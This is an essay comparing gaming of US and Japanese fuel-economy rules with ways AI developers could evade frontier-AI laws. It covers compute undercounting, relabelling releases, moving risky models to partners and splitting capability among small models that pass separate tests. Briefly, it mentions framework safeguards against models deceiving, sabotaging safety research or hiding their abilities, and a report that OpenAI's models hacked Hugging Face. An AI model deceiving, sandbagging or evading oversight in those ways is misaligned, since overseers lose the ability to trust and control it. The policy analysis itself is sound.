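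Under NHTSA's proposal, three rows of seats would no longer make a vehicle a truck, because the agency now considers a third row a sign that a vehicle is for carrying people. To keep vehicles that do heavy work in the truck class, it proposed a "light-duty work factor", a weighted sum of how much a vehicle can carry and how much it can tow. Towing capacity counts for more, partly because it varies much more between vehicles. S&P Global Mobility, an automotive research firm, expected minivans and most three-row SUVs with car-like construction to be reclassified as cars unless they passed another truck test.

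These tests would be harder to pass with cosmetic changes, but not impossible. NHTSA notes that a towing package can be little more than a hitch and some wiring, and that it often releases capacity the vehicle already has. A carmaker could keep a model in the truck class by making the package standard, even if few owners ever towed a trailer. An unused hitch does little harm, but the test would still measure a vehicle's capability, when the easier standard is meant to reflect how people use it.

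The final rule, which NHTSA's administrator signed in September 2026, amended the vehicle classes. Cuccio (2026), in *Your Truck Could Be Considered A 'Car' Thanks To This Federal Rule*, describes it as changing the criteria for a light truck to suit the modern market. ABC News reports a later starting date than the one proposed, and other details may also have changed.

Even a perfect definition would not save any fuel by itself. Moving crossovers back into the car fleet has the opposite effect to the wagon example. The agency expected both of a carmaker's averages to fall, although its vehicles would burn no more fuel in total, so it proposed to change the targets to suit the new fleets. As long as the fine for missing a target is zero, a carmaker gains almost nothing from reclassifying a vehicle. Law360's *NHTSA Fuel Economy Regs Overhaul Crushes EV Ambitions* describes the new standards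 as "seemingly inconsequential".

NHTSA considered changing the definition in 2010 and again in 2012, when it acknowledged that carmakers might redesign vehicles to get the easier targets. It decided to watch the market instead, and proposed a fix in 2025, after the truck share had grown for more than a decade.

### The boundaries in AI rules

AI rules have at least five boundaries that a developer might want to be on the right side of.

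| Boundary | What depends on it | How a developer could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier or not | Most duties in the state laws | Keep a capable model just outside the definition |
| New or modified | Whether a release needs a new report | Describe a major change as an update |
| Released or internal | Whether the public gets a report | Keep the model for staff, or call early customers testers |
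| Model or system | What evaluators test | Add abilities through the surrounding software |
| Open or closed | Some of the EU's documentation duties | Publish the parameters but keep important restrictions |

How much a company gains by moving a model into an easier class depends on its other models. If Larkfield's flagship stopped counting as a frontier model, Larkfield would have none left and would escape most of the state laws. A company with ten frontier models would still have to maintain a safety framework after reclassifying one, though the framework might no longer cover that model. Duties that apply to all of a company's models reduce the benefit of reclassifying any one of them.

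Carmakers had to change something physical to qualify, even if it was only a seat or a suspension, but an AI developer can sometimes qualify by changing a label. SB 53 bases its definition of a frontier model on training compute, so a developer can't escape the definition by calling the model something else. But whether a modification is substantial depends largely on the developer's own framework, so the developer can move that boundary much more easily.

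OpenAI called GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking "new model versions" and published an addendum to an earlier safety report rather than a full new one. The addendum gave updated results for the company's standard safety tests, which OpenAI had expanded to cover users with signs of psychosis or an unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. A shorter report is sensible when a model has changed only a little, and nothing here suggests gaming. But the company decides when an addendum is enough, and an outsider could check that decision only with results from tests the company might not have run.

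Changes in the technology have made the boundary between a model and a system hard to apply, even for a company that wants to apply it honestly. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 covers a main model, a "thinking" model and smaller versions of each. It also covers gpt-5-thinking-pro, which is the thinking model with a setting that does more computing in parallel while it answers. The parameters are the same, so in one sense this is the same model, but customers get a more capable product. A rule that required tests only of new parameters would miss the difference. OpenAI included all of these in one report, although it focused on the two largest models and put results for others in an appendix. There is no sign that it exploited the unclear boundary.

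The EU excuses free and open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk, so it matters which models count as open. Meta called its Llama models open source, but the licence for several versions required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of the term, objected to Meta's description. Meta had commercial reasons to use the word before the EU's duties began, so the label isn't good evidence that it was trying to avoid them. Still, the dispute shows why a regulator should define "open" by what a licence permits.

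A company can also gain from a boundary that covers other companies. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI wanted California to strengthen SB 53, although it had lobbied against the law the year before. The request came a month after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. One expert told Fortune that stronger rules might also help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, but a legislature should ask who would be on each side of any boundary that a developer recommends. NHTSA might likewise have been more cautious about approval from Ford and International Harvester.

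### GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and advertised it as its "largest and best model for chat yet". The Verge quoted an early version of the model's system card, the safety report OpenAI publishes with a release, as saying GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model. OpenAI soon removed that statement, and the current version's account of the model's training begins with the words "Pushing the frontier".

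This is a poor example of gaming, even though it looks inconsistent, because the label didn't exempt OpenAI from anything. SB 53 didn't exist yet, and OpenAI published the system card anyway, reporting extensive safety tests and no significant increase in risk compared with existing models. The early version also justified the label by saying that GPT-4.5 did worse than OpenAI's reasoning models on most tests of dangerous capabilities. Those models were smaller but spent longer working on each answer. GPT-4.5 was at the frontier in size and would probably have counted as a frontier model under SB 53's compute definition, but OpenAI had a fair case that it wasn't at the frontier in capability. The evidence best supports the explanation that models had outgrown the boundary, since "frontier" had once meant both the largest models and the most capable ones.

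OpenAI launched the GPT-4.1 family of models on 14 April 2025 without a system card. TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) quotes a company spokesperson who said that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and would therefore not get its own system card. According to OpenAI, the models outperformed some of its existing ones on certain tests, particularly in programming.

OpenAI's position was again defensible. When it added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT in May, its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, argued that the model wasn't more intelligent than o3, a reasoning model OpenAI had released in April. If the most capable model has already been thoroughly assessed, a weaker one may add little risk. But a weaker model can have weaker safeguards, and people may use it for different purposes. A short report would have let outsiders check whether GPT-4.1 added risk. OpenAI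 later included a smaller model in its GPT-5 report, which also covers the successor to GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest GPT-4.1 model.

There is no evidence that OpenAI changed GPT-4.1 to keep it out of the frontier class, the way Subaru changed the Outback. Most likely, OpenAI classified the model honestly under its own definition of "frontier", which saved it some work. The system card was voluntary, so OpenAI broke no rule. Today, California would require a report only if GPT-4.1 took more than 10^26 operations to train, and OpenAI has not published that figure. A legal definition stops companies from choosing their own meaning of "frontier", but outsiders may still be unable to check whether a model meets it.

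### GPT-5.3-Codex

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released on 5 February 2026, arose under a law already in force. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out its approach to safety, has a "high" class for models with dangerous cybersecurity abilities. Fortune (2026) reported on the day of the release that Sam Altman had announced GPT-5.3-Codex was the first OpenAI model to reach that class. The company said it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks, but was treating it as high-risk as a precaution. It introduced safety training, automated monitoring and restrictions on who could use the most advanced capabilities.

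A few days later, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's framework required safeguards to prevent models with high cybersecurity risk from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their true abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release. Safeguards against misuse by customers wouldn't meet this requirement, which concerns what the model might do on its own.

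OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. OpenAI interprets it to require the extra safeguards only if a model has high cybersecurity capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for a long time. OpenAI did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability. But it conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the model's safety report.

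OpenAI put GPT-5.3-Codex in the stricter cybersecurity class when it could have argued that the evidence was too weak, so this isn't a simple case of a company hiding a dangerous model in an easy class. The dispute was over what the stricter class required. OpenAI's interpretation also makes some sense, because a model that can't work alone for long has fewer chances to sabotage anything.

The most troubling part is the timing, because OpenAI explained the narrower meaning in the same report that announced the model, just when that meaning helped it. A carmaker can't build a vehicle and then decide that meeting three of the off-road measurements is enough when the rule requires four. Proof that OpenAI had used this interpretation in earlier internal decisions would be good evidence of an honest reading, but gaming would be a more likely explanation if the interpretation first appeared while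 the company was preparing the release. The public facts show that the boundary was badly written, but not that OpenAI deliberately exploited it.

SB 53 makes this kind of dispute likely because companies write the frameworks they must obey. California already requires large developers to justify material changes to a framework. It could also require them to publish any interpretation that removes a safeguard before they rely on it to release a model. The state could then check whether the interpretation was published before the release, without having to prove what the company originally meant.

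## Targets that depend on size: vehicle footprint and training compute

A carmaker can get an easier fuel-economy target by making a car bigger, without moving it into the truck class. Since model year 2011, CAFE has set each vehicle's target by its footprint, which is its wheelbase (the distance between the front and rear axles) multiplied by its track width (the distance between the left and right wheels). Economists call such a rule attribute-based because its strictness depends on a product feature other than the one the government wants to change. AI laws with a training-compute threshold are also attribute-based, but they become stricter, not easier, as compute increases.

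### The footprint curve

In model year 2012, the smallest cars had a target of about 36 mpg and the largest about 28 mpg, according to *Four proposals to improve the design of fuel economy standards* (2025), a University of Chicago article. For cars with footprints between 41 and 56 square feet, the formula was roughly:

Target in gallons per 100 miles = 0.606 + 0.0531 × footprint in square feet

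Outside that range, the target stayed flat. A small car with an 8.4-foot wheelbase and a 5-foot track width had a footprint of 42 square feet, so its target was 2.84 gallons per 100 miles, or 35.3 mpg. A large car with a 10-foot wheelbase and a 5.4-foot track width had a footprint of 54 square feet and a target of 28.8 mpg.

Suppose a carmaker sells 100,000 of each. The small car gets 34 mpg and the large one gets 30.

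| Car | Footprint | Target | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small car | 42 sq ft | 35.3 mpg | 34 mpg | Misses by 1.3 |
| Large car | 54 sq ft | 28.8 mpg | 30 mpg | Beats by 1.2 |
| Both, as a fleet | | 31.7 mpg | 31.9 mpg | Beats by 0.2 |

The company meets its fleet target, which is the sales-weighted harmonic mean of the two cars' targets. The car that burns less fuel makes it harder for the company to comply, and the one that burns more makes it easier.

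Now suppose buyers switch and the company sells 150,000 small cars and 50,000 large ones. Its average rises to 32.9 mpg, but its target rises to 33.4 mpg, so it no longer complies. This happens even though its cars burn about 2 million fewer gallons a year if each travels 10,000 miles. Under a flat standard of 32 mpg, the same switch would have brought the company into compliance. The footprint curve therefore removes most of the reward for mix shifting between sizes.

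### Why regulators chose footprint

With footprint targets, a company gains little by selling smaller cars and has to improve the cars it already sells. This was intentional, because NHTSA blames CAFE's early flat standards for making cars smaller and more dangerous.

Regulators could have used weight, as Europe, Japan and China did. *Research questions for the midterm CAFE review*, an article from the research institute Resources for the Future, explains one argument against this. If a carmaker replaces steel with aluminium, the car burns less fuel, but a weight-based rule would give it a harder target because it is lighter. A footprint-based target would stay the same because the car's footprint hasn't changed.

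Another motive, besides safety, was concern about the effect on American carmakers, which the engineer Steven Skerlos mentions in *CAFE standards create profit incentive for larger vehicles* (2011), a press release about research at the University of Michigan. American carmakers sold many large vehicles, so a flat standard would have cost them more than it cost companies that specialised in small cars.

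However, the curve also lets carmakers comply by making their cars larger. If the company in the example lengthens its small car's wheelbase by about seven inches, the footprint grows to 45 square feet and the target falls to 33.4 mpg. The extra metal might reduce the car's fuel economy from 34 to 33.5 mpg, so the car would burn more fuel but meet its target, which it missed before.

How much this is worth depends on the penalty. A company that sold only this car would have saved about $70 per car in fines at the old rate of $55 per mile per gallon, and about $180 at the later rate of $140. That is little compared with the cost of redesigning a car, though a company already planning a redesign could add the inches cheaply. The EPA's greenhouse-gas limits also depended on footprint, and a carmaker couldn't pay a fine instead of meeting them, so the incentive was probably larger than the CAFE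 fines alone.

### What carmakers did with the curve

Whitefoot and Skerlos (2012), in *Design incentives to increase vehicle size*, simulated how carmakers would respond to footprint-based fuel economy targets. In their model, a few large companies choose designs and prices in response to one another. A company can change a vehicle's dimensions, add fuel-saving technology, or accept slower acceleration in return for better fuel economy. Whitefoot and Skerlos tried a wide range of assumptions about how much buyers would pay for size or acceleration, because the exact amounts were unknown.

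Science & Enterprise reports on a study of 21 scenarios with 473 vehicles, in which vehicles got bigger in all but one scenario. In that one, buyers were assumed to care little about size and a lot about acceleration. In the others, the average 2014 vehicle grew by 1 to 16 square feet, which reduced the fuel economy improvement intended by the standards by 1 to 4 mpg. Skerlos compared the extra emissions to those of three to ten coal-fired power plants. The Mackinac Center, a Michigan think tank, notes that the incentive to make vehicles bigger was stronger for light trucks than for cars.

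This is good evidence that the incentive exists, since it appears under nearly every assumption. The size of the effect is much less certain. An increase of 16 square feet is more than the difference between the small and large cars in the example above, and carmakers were unlikely to redesign their whole range that much by 2014.

The actual increase in average footprint was closer to the bottom of the range. Resources' *How much do regulations for fuel economy and emissions incentivize the production of larger vehicles?* puts it at about 4 percent, or roughly 2 square feet, between 2011 and 2022. Over the same period, cars fell from about 65 percent of sales to 40 percent as buyers moved to light trucks.

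That shift alone could account for the growth. Suppose the average car has a footprint of 46 square feet and the average light truck 54, and neither changes. With cars at 65 percent of sales, the overall average is 48.8 square feet. With cars at 40 percent, it is 50.8, or 4 percent more. These sizes are illustrative, and the real averages also reflect new models and redesigns. Still, the 4 percent growth is poor evidence that carmakers enlarged vehicles to get easier footprint targets. Easier standards for trucks, cheap fuel and changing tastes could all have moved sales towards trucks.

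The figure doesn't rule out an effect either. Without the curve, carmakers might have met rising standards partly by making their vehicles smaller, as they did in the 1970s. In that case the curve would have kept vehicles larger even if the average had never grown. Footprint targets probably made American vehicles somewhat larger than they would otherwise have been, but by much less than in the worst scenarios.

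### Japan's weight classes

The clearest evidence that carmakers change a product to get an easier target comes from Japan, where fuel-economy targets depended on weight. All cars in a weight class had the same target, and each heavier class had a lower one. The economists Koichiro Ito and James Sallee studied the weights of cars on the Japanese market in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (2018).

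Ito and Sallee found large clusters of cars just above the weight-class boundaries. According to the University of Chicago's summary, carmakers added just enough weight to reach the next class. Ito and Sallee estimated that the rule had made about 10 percent of the cars on sale heavier, by an average of 110 kilograms. When the government moved the boundaries, the clusters moved too. This is hard to explain without the rule, because drivers have no reason to want a car slightly heavier than each new boundary.

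*Fuel standards are supersizing our vehicles*, from the University of Chicago's energy institute (EPIC), treats Japan as a warning about American standards. Both systems reward larger vehicles, but companies respond to them differently because Japan's targets changed in steps as vehicle size increased, while America's change continuously.

Suppose cars under 1,200 kilograms must reach 40 mpg, and those from 1,200 to 1,300 kilograms must reach 36. Each 1 mpg reduction in the target is worth $100 to the carmaker, and each extra 10 kilograms costs it $50. A target that fell smoothly with weight, with the same overall strictness, would drop by 0.4 mpg for every extra 10 kilograms.

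| Car's weight | Extra weight to reach 1,200 kg | Cost | Gain with steps | Gain with a slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,190 kg | 10 kg | $50 | $400 | $40 |
| 1,150 kg | 50 kg | $250 | $400 | $200 |
| 1,110 kg | 90 kg | $450 | $400 | $360 |

With steps, the carmaker makes the first two cars heavier and leaves the third alone. With the slope, it leaves all three alone, because adding weight always costs more than it gains. If extra weight cost only $30 per 10 kilograms, the slope would give the carmaker a reason to make every car heavier. The steps would still give it no reason to go past 1,200 kilograms unless it could profitably reach 1,300. So steps cause large changes to products near a boundary, while slopes tend to cause smaller changes to many products.

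A slope's effects are also much harder to detect. If every American car grew by an inch, there would be no cluster to find, and a researcher would have to estimate how big the cars would have been under a different rule. This is one reason the American evidence depends heavily on simulation.

Another option is a flat standard with credit trading. High (2018), in *Size-based standards incentivize automakers to increase size of cars, study finds*, reports on research that found footprint rules less effective and more costly than this option. Makers of large cars could buy credits instead of getting an easier target, so no company would gain by enlarging a car. But a flat standard would again reward companies for selling smaller cars, which could be good or bad depending on how dangerous those cars are.

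### Why a compute threshold works the other way

The threshold of 10^26 operations in the American state laws is a step, like Japan's weight classes for cars. A developer has no frontier-model duties for a model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations, but has all of them for one trained with 1.01 × 10^26. AI developers avoid these duties by staying below the threshold, whereas Japanese carmakers avoided a strict target by moving a car into a heavier class.

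| Rule | As the number grows | What a company gains by doing | Where products would cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| American footprint slope | Target gradually gets easier | Making vehicles somewhat larger | Nowhere in particular |
| Japanese weight steps | Target suddenly gets easier | Adding weight to reach the next class | Just above each boundary |
| AI compute threshold | Duties suddenly get stricter | Using, or reporting, less training compute | Just below the threshold |

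The direction of the response matters because it can increase or reduce the harm. A carmaker that enlarges a vehicle usually makes it burn more fuel, which works against the purpose of the law. A developer that uses less compute than it had planned may end up with a less capable model, which is probably safer for the public. In that case, staying below the compute threshold is compliance rather than a loophole, like driving at 54 miles per hour under a limit of 55.

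Staying below a training-compute threshold becomes a loophole if the developer gets the same capability another way, such as by finding a more efficient training method, using compute that the law doesn't count, or letting the model use more compute when it answers a question. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warns that the EU and US thresholds assume that larger pretraining runs are the main source of new capabilities. Reasoning models weaken that assumption. The EU's threshold refers to the cumulative compute used for training, and Caputo thinks regulators would have to interpret that phrase quite broadly to cover what reasoning adds.

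Staying under the compute threshold, like reclassifying a model, is worth most to a developer with no other frontier models, because one large training run would bring the whole company under the law. But a run of this size can cost tens of millions of dollars or more, and the paperwork required by today's state laws costs little in comparison, so few companies would weaken their best product to avoid it. More would do so if crossing the threshold meant waiting a year for a licence.

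A government could increase requirements gradually with training compute instead of imposing them all at one threshold, for example by requiring more hours of outside testing for models trained with more compute. Developers would then not gain much by stopping at a particular amount of compute. But many duties, such as reporting an accident, can't be scaled this way because a company either fulfills them or doesn't.

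### What counts as training compute

A developer can also stay below the threshold by leaving some compute out of its count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) describes several kinds of work that contribute to a model but that a narrow count would omit. Suppose Larkfield develops a new model as follows.

| Work behind the new model | Operations | In a narrow count? |
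|---|---|---|
| Training the model itself, including reinforcement learning | 7 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Training a "teacher" model for the new one to imitate | 4 × 10^25 | No |
| Generating artificial training data | 10^25 | No |
| Training versions that Larkfield then discarded | 2 × 10^25 | No |
| Total | 1.4 × 10^26 | 7 × 10^25 |

The model is above the threshold under one count and well below it under the other. The state laws count compute from the original training run and later modifications, but their wording doesn't clearly include compute used for a separate teacher model, synthetic data or discarded versions.

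Casper and colleagues give the real example of DeepSeek, which reported that its V3 model had cost less than $6 million to develop directly. That figure left out the cost of developing R1, a more powerful DeepSeek model that V3 had learned from. The omission shows how far a narrow count can fall below the full cost of a capable model, though it isn't gaming either, because DeepSeek wasn't trying to avoid a legal threshold.

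One proposal would count all the computing that a developer spends on a project, including discarded work. The Frontier Model Forum, a group of large AI companies, recommends a narrower method that excludes discarded versions and repeated computation. The companies have a point that the boundary of a "project" is unclear. If a developer's researchers discover a better training method and use it in five models, it isn't obvious which model's total should include the computing spent on that research. But the narrower method makes it easy for a company to reclassify work so that it isn't counted, and the companies recommending it would do the counting themselves.

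Casper and colleagues would exempt the computing behind open models and data that a developer gets free from others, partly because the developer often couldn't find out the figure. This creates another loophole, since Larkfield could publish a half-trained model, download it again and call it a free resource. They suggest still counting anything the same developer released within, say, the previous six months, and treating companies in a formal partnership as one developer. Two companies that cooperated without a contract might still avoid being counted together.

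The other exemption is for work that only reduces risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests. It removes a reason for developers near the threshold to skip safety training, but gives them a reason to describe ordinary training as safety work. Casper and colleagues would require an itemised report with an auditable justification for each exemption.

They also recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which would trigger the rules. Synthetic data is cheap but takes a lot of computing to produce, while data written by experts is expensive but takes almost no computing, so a developer can lower one figure by raising the other. SB 1047, by contrast, covered a model only if it exceeded both thresholds, so a developer could avoid the rules by staying under whichever was easier.

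Limits on a company's total computing have similar problems. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose a definition for a limit on the computing that companies use to make AI more capable. Because they assume companies will relabel work to get around the limit, they would rather include harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. They say the simplest solution would be to count everything an AI company does, but they don't recommend it because a company should be able to use its remaining computing for safety.

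### Capable models below the threshold

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of that year's Claude models, including some at the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that he attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms. According to 机器之心, Kaplan also thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any training run above 10^26 operations, even with no limit on the pace of its research. Such a developer would be outside all three state laws.

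*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification from Anthropic that the figures include reinforcement learning, so its omission doesn't explain why they are low. Vladimir Nesov notes in a reply that, given the word "most", Anthropic's largest models could still have taken more than 10^26 operations. One such model is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer under the law.

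This is strong evidence that the threshold misses capable models, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic kept its models small to avoid the law. Computing is expensive, so every developer wants to train good models with less of it, and would do so even without SB 53. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, wrote that many of the models took far less than 10^26 operations, whereas a developer trying to get as much capability as possible without crossing the threshold would stop just short of it. Anthropic has also been asking since June 2026 for the threshold to be lowered to 10^25 operations for large developers, which would presumably cover more of its own models.

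A lower threshold would help only temporarily. If training became three times as efficient every year, a developer could reach today's capability with a tenth of the compute in about two years. The legislature would then have to lower the threshold again, and each reduction would cover more models that nobody considers dangerous.

### What clustering would show

If developers were avoiding the threshold, researchers would expect to find unusually many models just below 10^26 operations, perhaps between 8 × 10^25 and 9.9 × 10^25, and unusually few just above. This is the reverse of the pattern that Ito and Sallee found. The cluster would be stronger evidence of avoidance if it appeared only after the laws passed, and stronger still if it were missing among developers with revenue under $500 million, who have much less to gain by staying below the threshold. If California lowered its threshold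 to 10^25, the cluster should move with it, as the clusters of Japanese cars did.

Nobody can run this test properly yet because AI developers seldom publish training compute, whereas Japanese carmakers publish the weight of every car. Researchers have to rely on outside estimates. If an estimate can be wrong by a factor of two, a model listed at 9 × 10^25 might be anywhere from 4.5 × 10^25 to 1.8 × 10^26, and the error would hide any cluster. McCandlish also thinks people tend to overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models, so those estimates may be consistently too high.

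Even a clear cluster wouldn't show whether the public was worse off. Some developers might have trained weaker models than they had planned, and others moved part of the work outside the count. The itemised reports that Casper and colleagues propose would help distinguish these cases. If a developer's counted compute stopped at 9.9 × 10^25 while its spending on teacher models and synthetic data kept rising, it would be hard to believe that its models were becoming less capable.

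### Whether another measure would be harder to game

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. A lower loss usually means a more capable model. Under his proposal, developers would not go below an agreed loss until they got better at understanding and monitoring their models. Better algorithms lower the loss, as does more computing, so a loss limit avoids the main weakness of a compute threshold.

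Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but thinks it would make a poor limit. Loss leaves out everything that a model learns from reinforcement learning. In figures that 机器之心 reports, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored lower on Anthropic's index of general capability, 137 to 149. A tightening limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, before o3.

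Loss is also easier to distort than a car's size. A bigger car costs more to build, and some buyers won't want it. Customers don't choose a product by its pretraining loss, so a developer could change some details of training to make the loss look worse and still sell an equally good product. To get a lower score on tests of the finished model, the developer would have to make the product worse or lie about it, and Kaplan expects auditors to have a better chance of catching a lie. But those tests come after training, when the developer already has the model.

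## How developers might shift capability and risk between products

Carmakers have two more responses to fuel-economy standards, neither of which requires redesigning a vehicle. One is mix shifting, in which a company prices its economical cars low and its inefficient ones high until the average across its sales meets the standard. The other is leakage, in which fuel use falls among the vehicles a rule covers but rises among those it doesn't, such as new cars in another state or old cars already on the road. AI developers can also change their prices, and they can deploy models in places where a rule may not apply.

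### Pricing cars to meet an average

Jacobsen (2013), in *Evaluating US Fuel Economy Standards*, found that American carmakers bore almost all of the profit losses from tighter standards. In a 2012 version of the paper, Jacobsen explained this by sorting companies into three groups according to their record from 1990 to 2001. Toyota and Honda beat the 27.5 mpg standard for cars by an average of 2.5 and 4 mpg. BMW and Mercedes missed it every year and paid fines. Ford, General Motors and Chrysler stayed within 0.2 mpg of it on average, using surpluses from good years to cover shortfalls in bad ones.

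Only the American companies had a strong reason to adjust their prices, and the adjustment is clearest in Ford's. In years when Ford had a spare credit of 1 mpg about to expire, it charged 4.6 percent more for compact cars and 6.4 percent less for full-size ones, after allowing for the cars' features and for market-wide changes that year. Prices of midsize cars, which were close to the standard, hardly moved. So when Ford had no credits to spare, it sold compacts for less so that it could sell large cars and still meet the standard. Honda and Toyota showed no comparable pattern, which makes it less likely that something else caused Ford's. The evidence is weaker for Chrysler, and the same test showed no clear pattern for light trucks, perhaps because minivans and SUVs were transforming that market.

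Jacobsen then simulated a standard that was 1 mpg stricter, using survey data on the cars that 20,429 households owned and how far they drove. The American companies improved by 1 mpg, as the standard required. Their competitors' car fleets became 0.02 to 0.10 mpg less efficient because those companies gained customers who still wanted large cars. In the first year, General Motors lost 21 percent of its profit, while Honda and Toyota each gained almost 3 percent.

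Those losses are probably overestimated, because this version of the simulation let companies respond only by changing the mix of vehicles they sold. When Jacobsen also let them improve their vehicles, technology provided 88 percent of the gain in fuel economy, and ruling out changes to the mix raised the cost of saving a gallon by only 9 percent. The result depends on outside estimates of what the technology costs, but it suggests that a government can forbid this kind of offsetting without making compliance much more expensive, provided companies have affordable ways to improve their products.

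### Fuel savings that leak away

In the 2000s, California and 13 other states planned limits on greenhouse gases per mile that were stricter than the federal fuel-economy standard. A carmaker would have had to sell more efficient cars in those states, which would have raised its national average above the federal requirement. It could then have sold less efficient cars in the other states.

For example, suppose a carmaker sells equal numbers of cars in the strict states and in the rest of the country. The federal standard is an average of 4 gallons per 100 miles, which the company just meets. If the strict states require 3.5 gallons, the company can let its other cars rise to 4.5 and still average 4. New cars in the strict states would burn less fuel, but the country's new cars as a whole would burn as much as before.

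In *Unintended Consequences From Nested State and Federal Regulations*, Goulder, Jacobsen and van Benthem (2012) simulated this effect and estimated that 74 percent of the savings in the plan's first phase would have leaked away. The states avoided that by agreeing with the federal government on tighter national standards, but up to 65 percent could still have leaked in the second phase. These percentages were simulated, not observed, and depend on the model's assumptions about buyers and carmakers. The mechanism itself requires only a national average that companies would rather not meet.

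In a 2009 working paper from the same project, Goulder and colleagues found that if strict state rules pushed carmakers to invent better engines, this would save little extra fuel across the country. A company at the federal limit would use the better engines to sell more large cars in states without the strict rules. Leakage to new cars nearly disappeared only if new inventions accounted for more than 95 percent of the improvement in fuel economy, far above what engineering studies suggested.

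A portfolio average or cap could waste a safety breakthrough in the same way. If Larkfield found a cheap way to make its flagship safer, it could make its research model more dangerous and still comply. A per-model limit has a milder form of this problem. Larkfield could make the flagship more capable until it reached the limit again, but it couldn't use the flagship's improvement to offset added risk in another model.

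Goulder and the economist Robert Stavins note that federal policies usually avoid this leakage if they don't let manufacturers average across states. Current AI laws don't allow averaging, so California can be stricter than other states without legally allowing a developer to take more risks elsewhere.

Some savings are also lost through used cars. Tighter standards make new cars more expensive, especially large ones, which raises the value of old ones, so owners repair cars they would otherwise have scrapped. Jacobsen and van Benthem (2015), in *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy*, measured this by counting how many cars of each model and age disappeared from national registration records from one year to the next. To isolate the effect of a car's value, they used changes in gasoline prices, because expensive gasoline makes a used Toyota Prius more valuable compared with a used Camry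 without making it any harder to repair.

They found that a 10 percent rise in a used car's value cut the rate at which owners scrapped it by about 7 percent. Owners scrapped about 10.3 percent of 15-year-old vehicles each year, so a rise of that size would have reduced the figure to about 9.6 percent. They then used this response in a simulation of fuel-economy standards and calculated that 13 to 16 percent of the expected fuel savings would be lost. This is better evidence than the interstate estimate because it draws on data from real vehicles for the owners' response and simulates only the effect on fuel savings.

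AI rules that apply only to new models could likewise keep old ones in service. If each new flagship needed months of testing, Larkfield might go on selling the previous one, and customers who had downloaded an open-weight model could keep using it indefinitely. This would be less clearly harmful than it is for cars. An old model may have weak safeguards, but it is usually less capable than its replacement, so delaying the replacement could reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

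### Larkfield's cheapest way to comply

The car studies suggest asking what each way of complying would cost a company. Larkfield's three models score 4, 1 and 10 risk points, and the company wants to keep getting the work its research model does. The costs below are invented.

| Response | Cost | Highest score | Average score | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | $0 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
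| Make the research model safer | $100 million | 5 | 3.3 | 10 |
| Replace it with ten small models that work as a team | $30 million | 4 | 0.8 | 10 |
| Have an independent partner run it and buy the results | $10 million | 4 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Release a harmless fourth model | $1 million | 10 | 4 | 16 |

Each member of the team scores 0.5 when tested alone, though the team is as dangerous as the model it replaces.

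Under a **per-model limit of 6 points**, the harmless model doesn't help, because the research model still scores 10. Moving the research model to a partner doesn't help either if the law also covers the partner. The team of small models is then the cheapest option left. But if the limit covers only models on sale, Larkfield doesn't have to do anything.

**A portfolio average of 4.5 points.** Larkfield would choose the harmless model for $1 million.

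Under a portfolio cap of 12 points, Larkfield would pay $10 million to move the research model to a partner. Larkfield's own total would fall to 5, but the danger to the public would be at least as great as before. A regulator could prevent this by counting models that others run on Larkfield's behalf. Larkfield would then choose the team, which passes if the regulator simply adds up the separate scores.

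Under a **developer-wide duty**, Larkfield has no score to improve, so it gains little by moving risk among its own models. It might instead spend, say, $2 million writing a vague safety framework. Moving the research model to a partner would be worthwhile only if the duty were expensive, for instance if it required constant outside monitoring of everything the model did.

With these costs, Larkfield never chooses to make the research model safer. If doing so cost $500,000, it would be the cheapest way to meet any of the three numerical limits, and the research model would stay in use. The amounts matter less than the fact that each rule leaves a different cheap way to avoid making a model safer, so a regulator needs to know which one its own rule allows.

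### Small models in place of a large one

A developer could get around a per-model limit by dividing a job among many small models, or by distilling a large model into a small one. The distilled model might stay below a compute threshold, or score well on a test that doesn't measure what it has learned.

DeepSeek has shown that distillation can work very well. In January 2025 it released six small models trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them written with its much larger R1. One of them, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6 percent of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead applied reinforcement learning directly to the same starting model, the resulting model solved only 47 percent.

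This shows that developers can use the method, but not that regulation causes them to. DeepSeek had a reason to make small models without any American safety law, because they cost less to run. Developers also use teams of models because many jobs divide into parts. The experiments by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt on combining models don't show that ten small models can generally replace one large one. Small models may be a poor substitute on problems that need one very good idea, and a developer would then have to give up that ability or make the large model safer.

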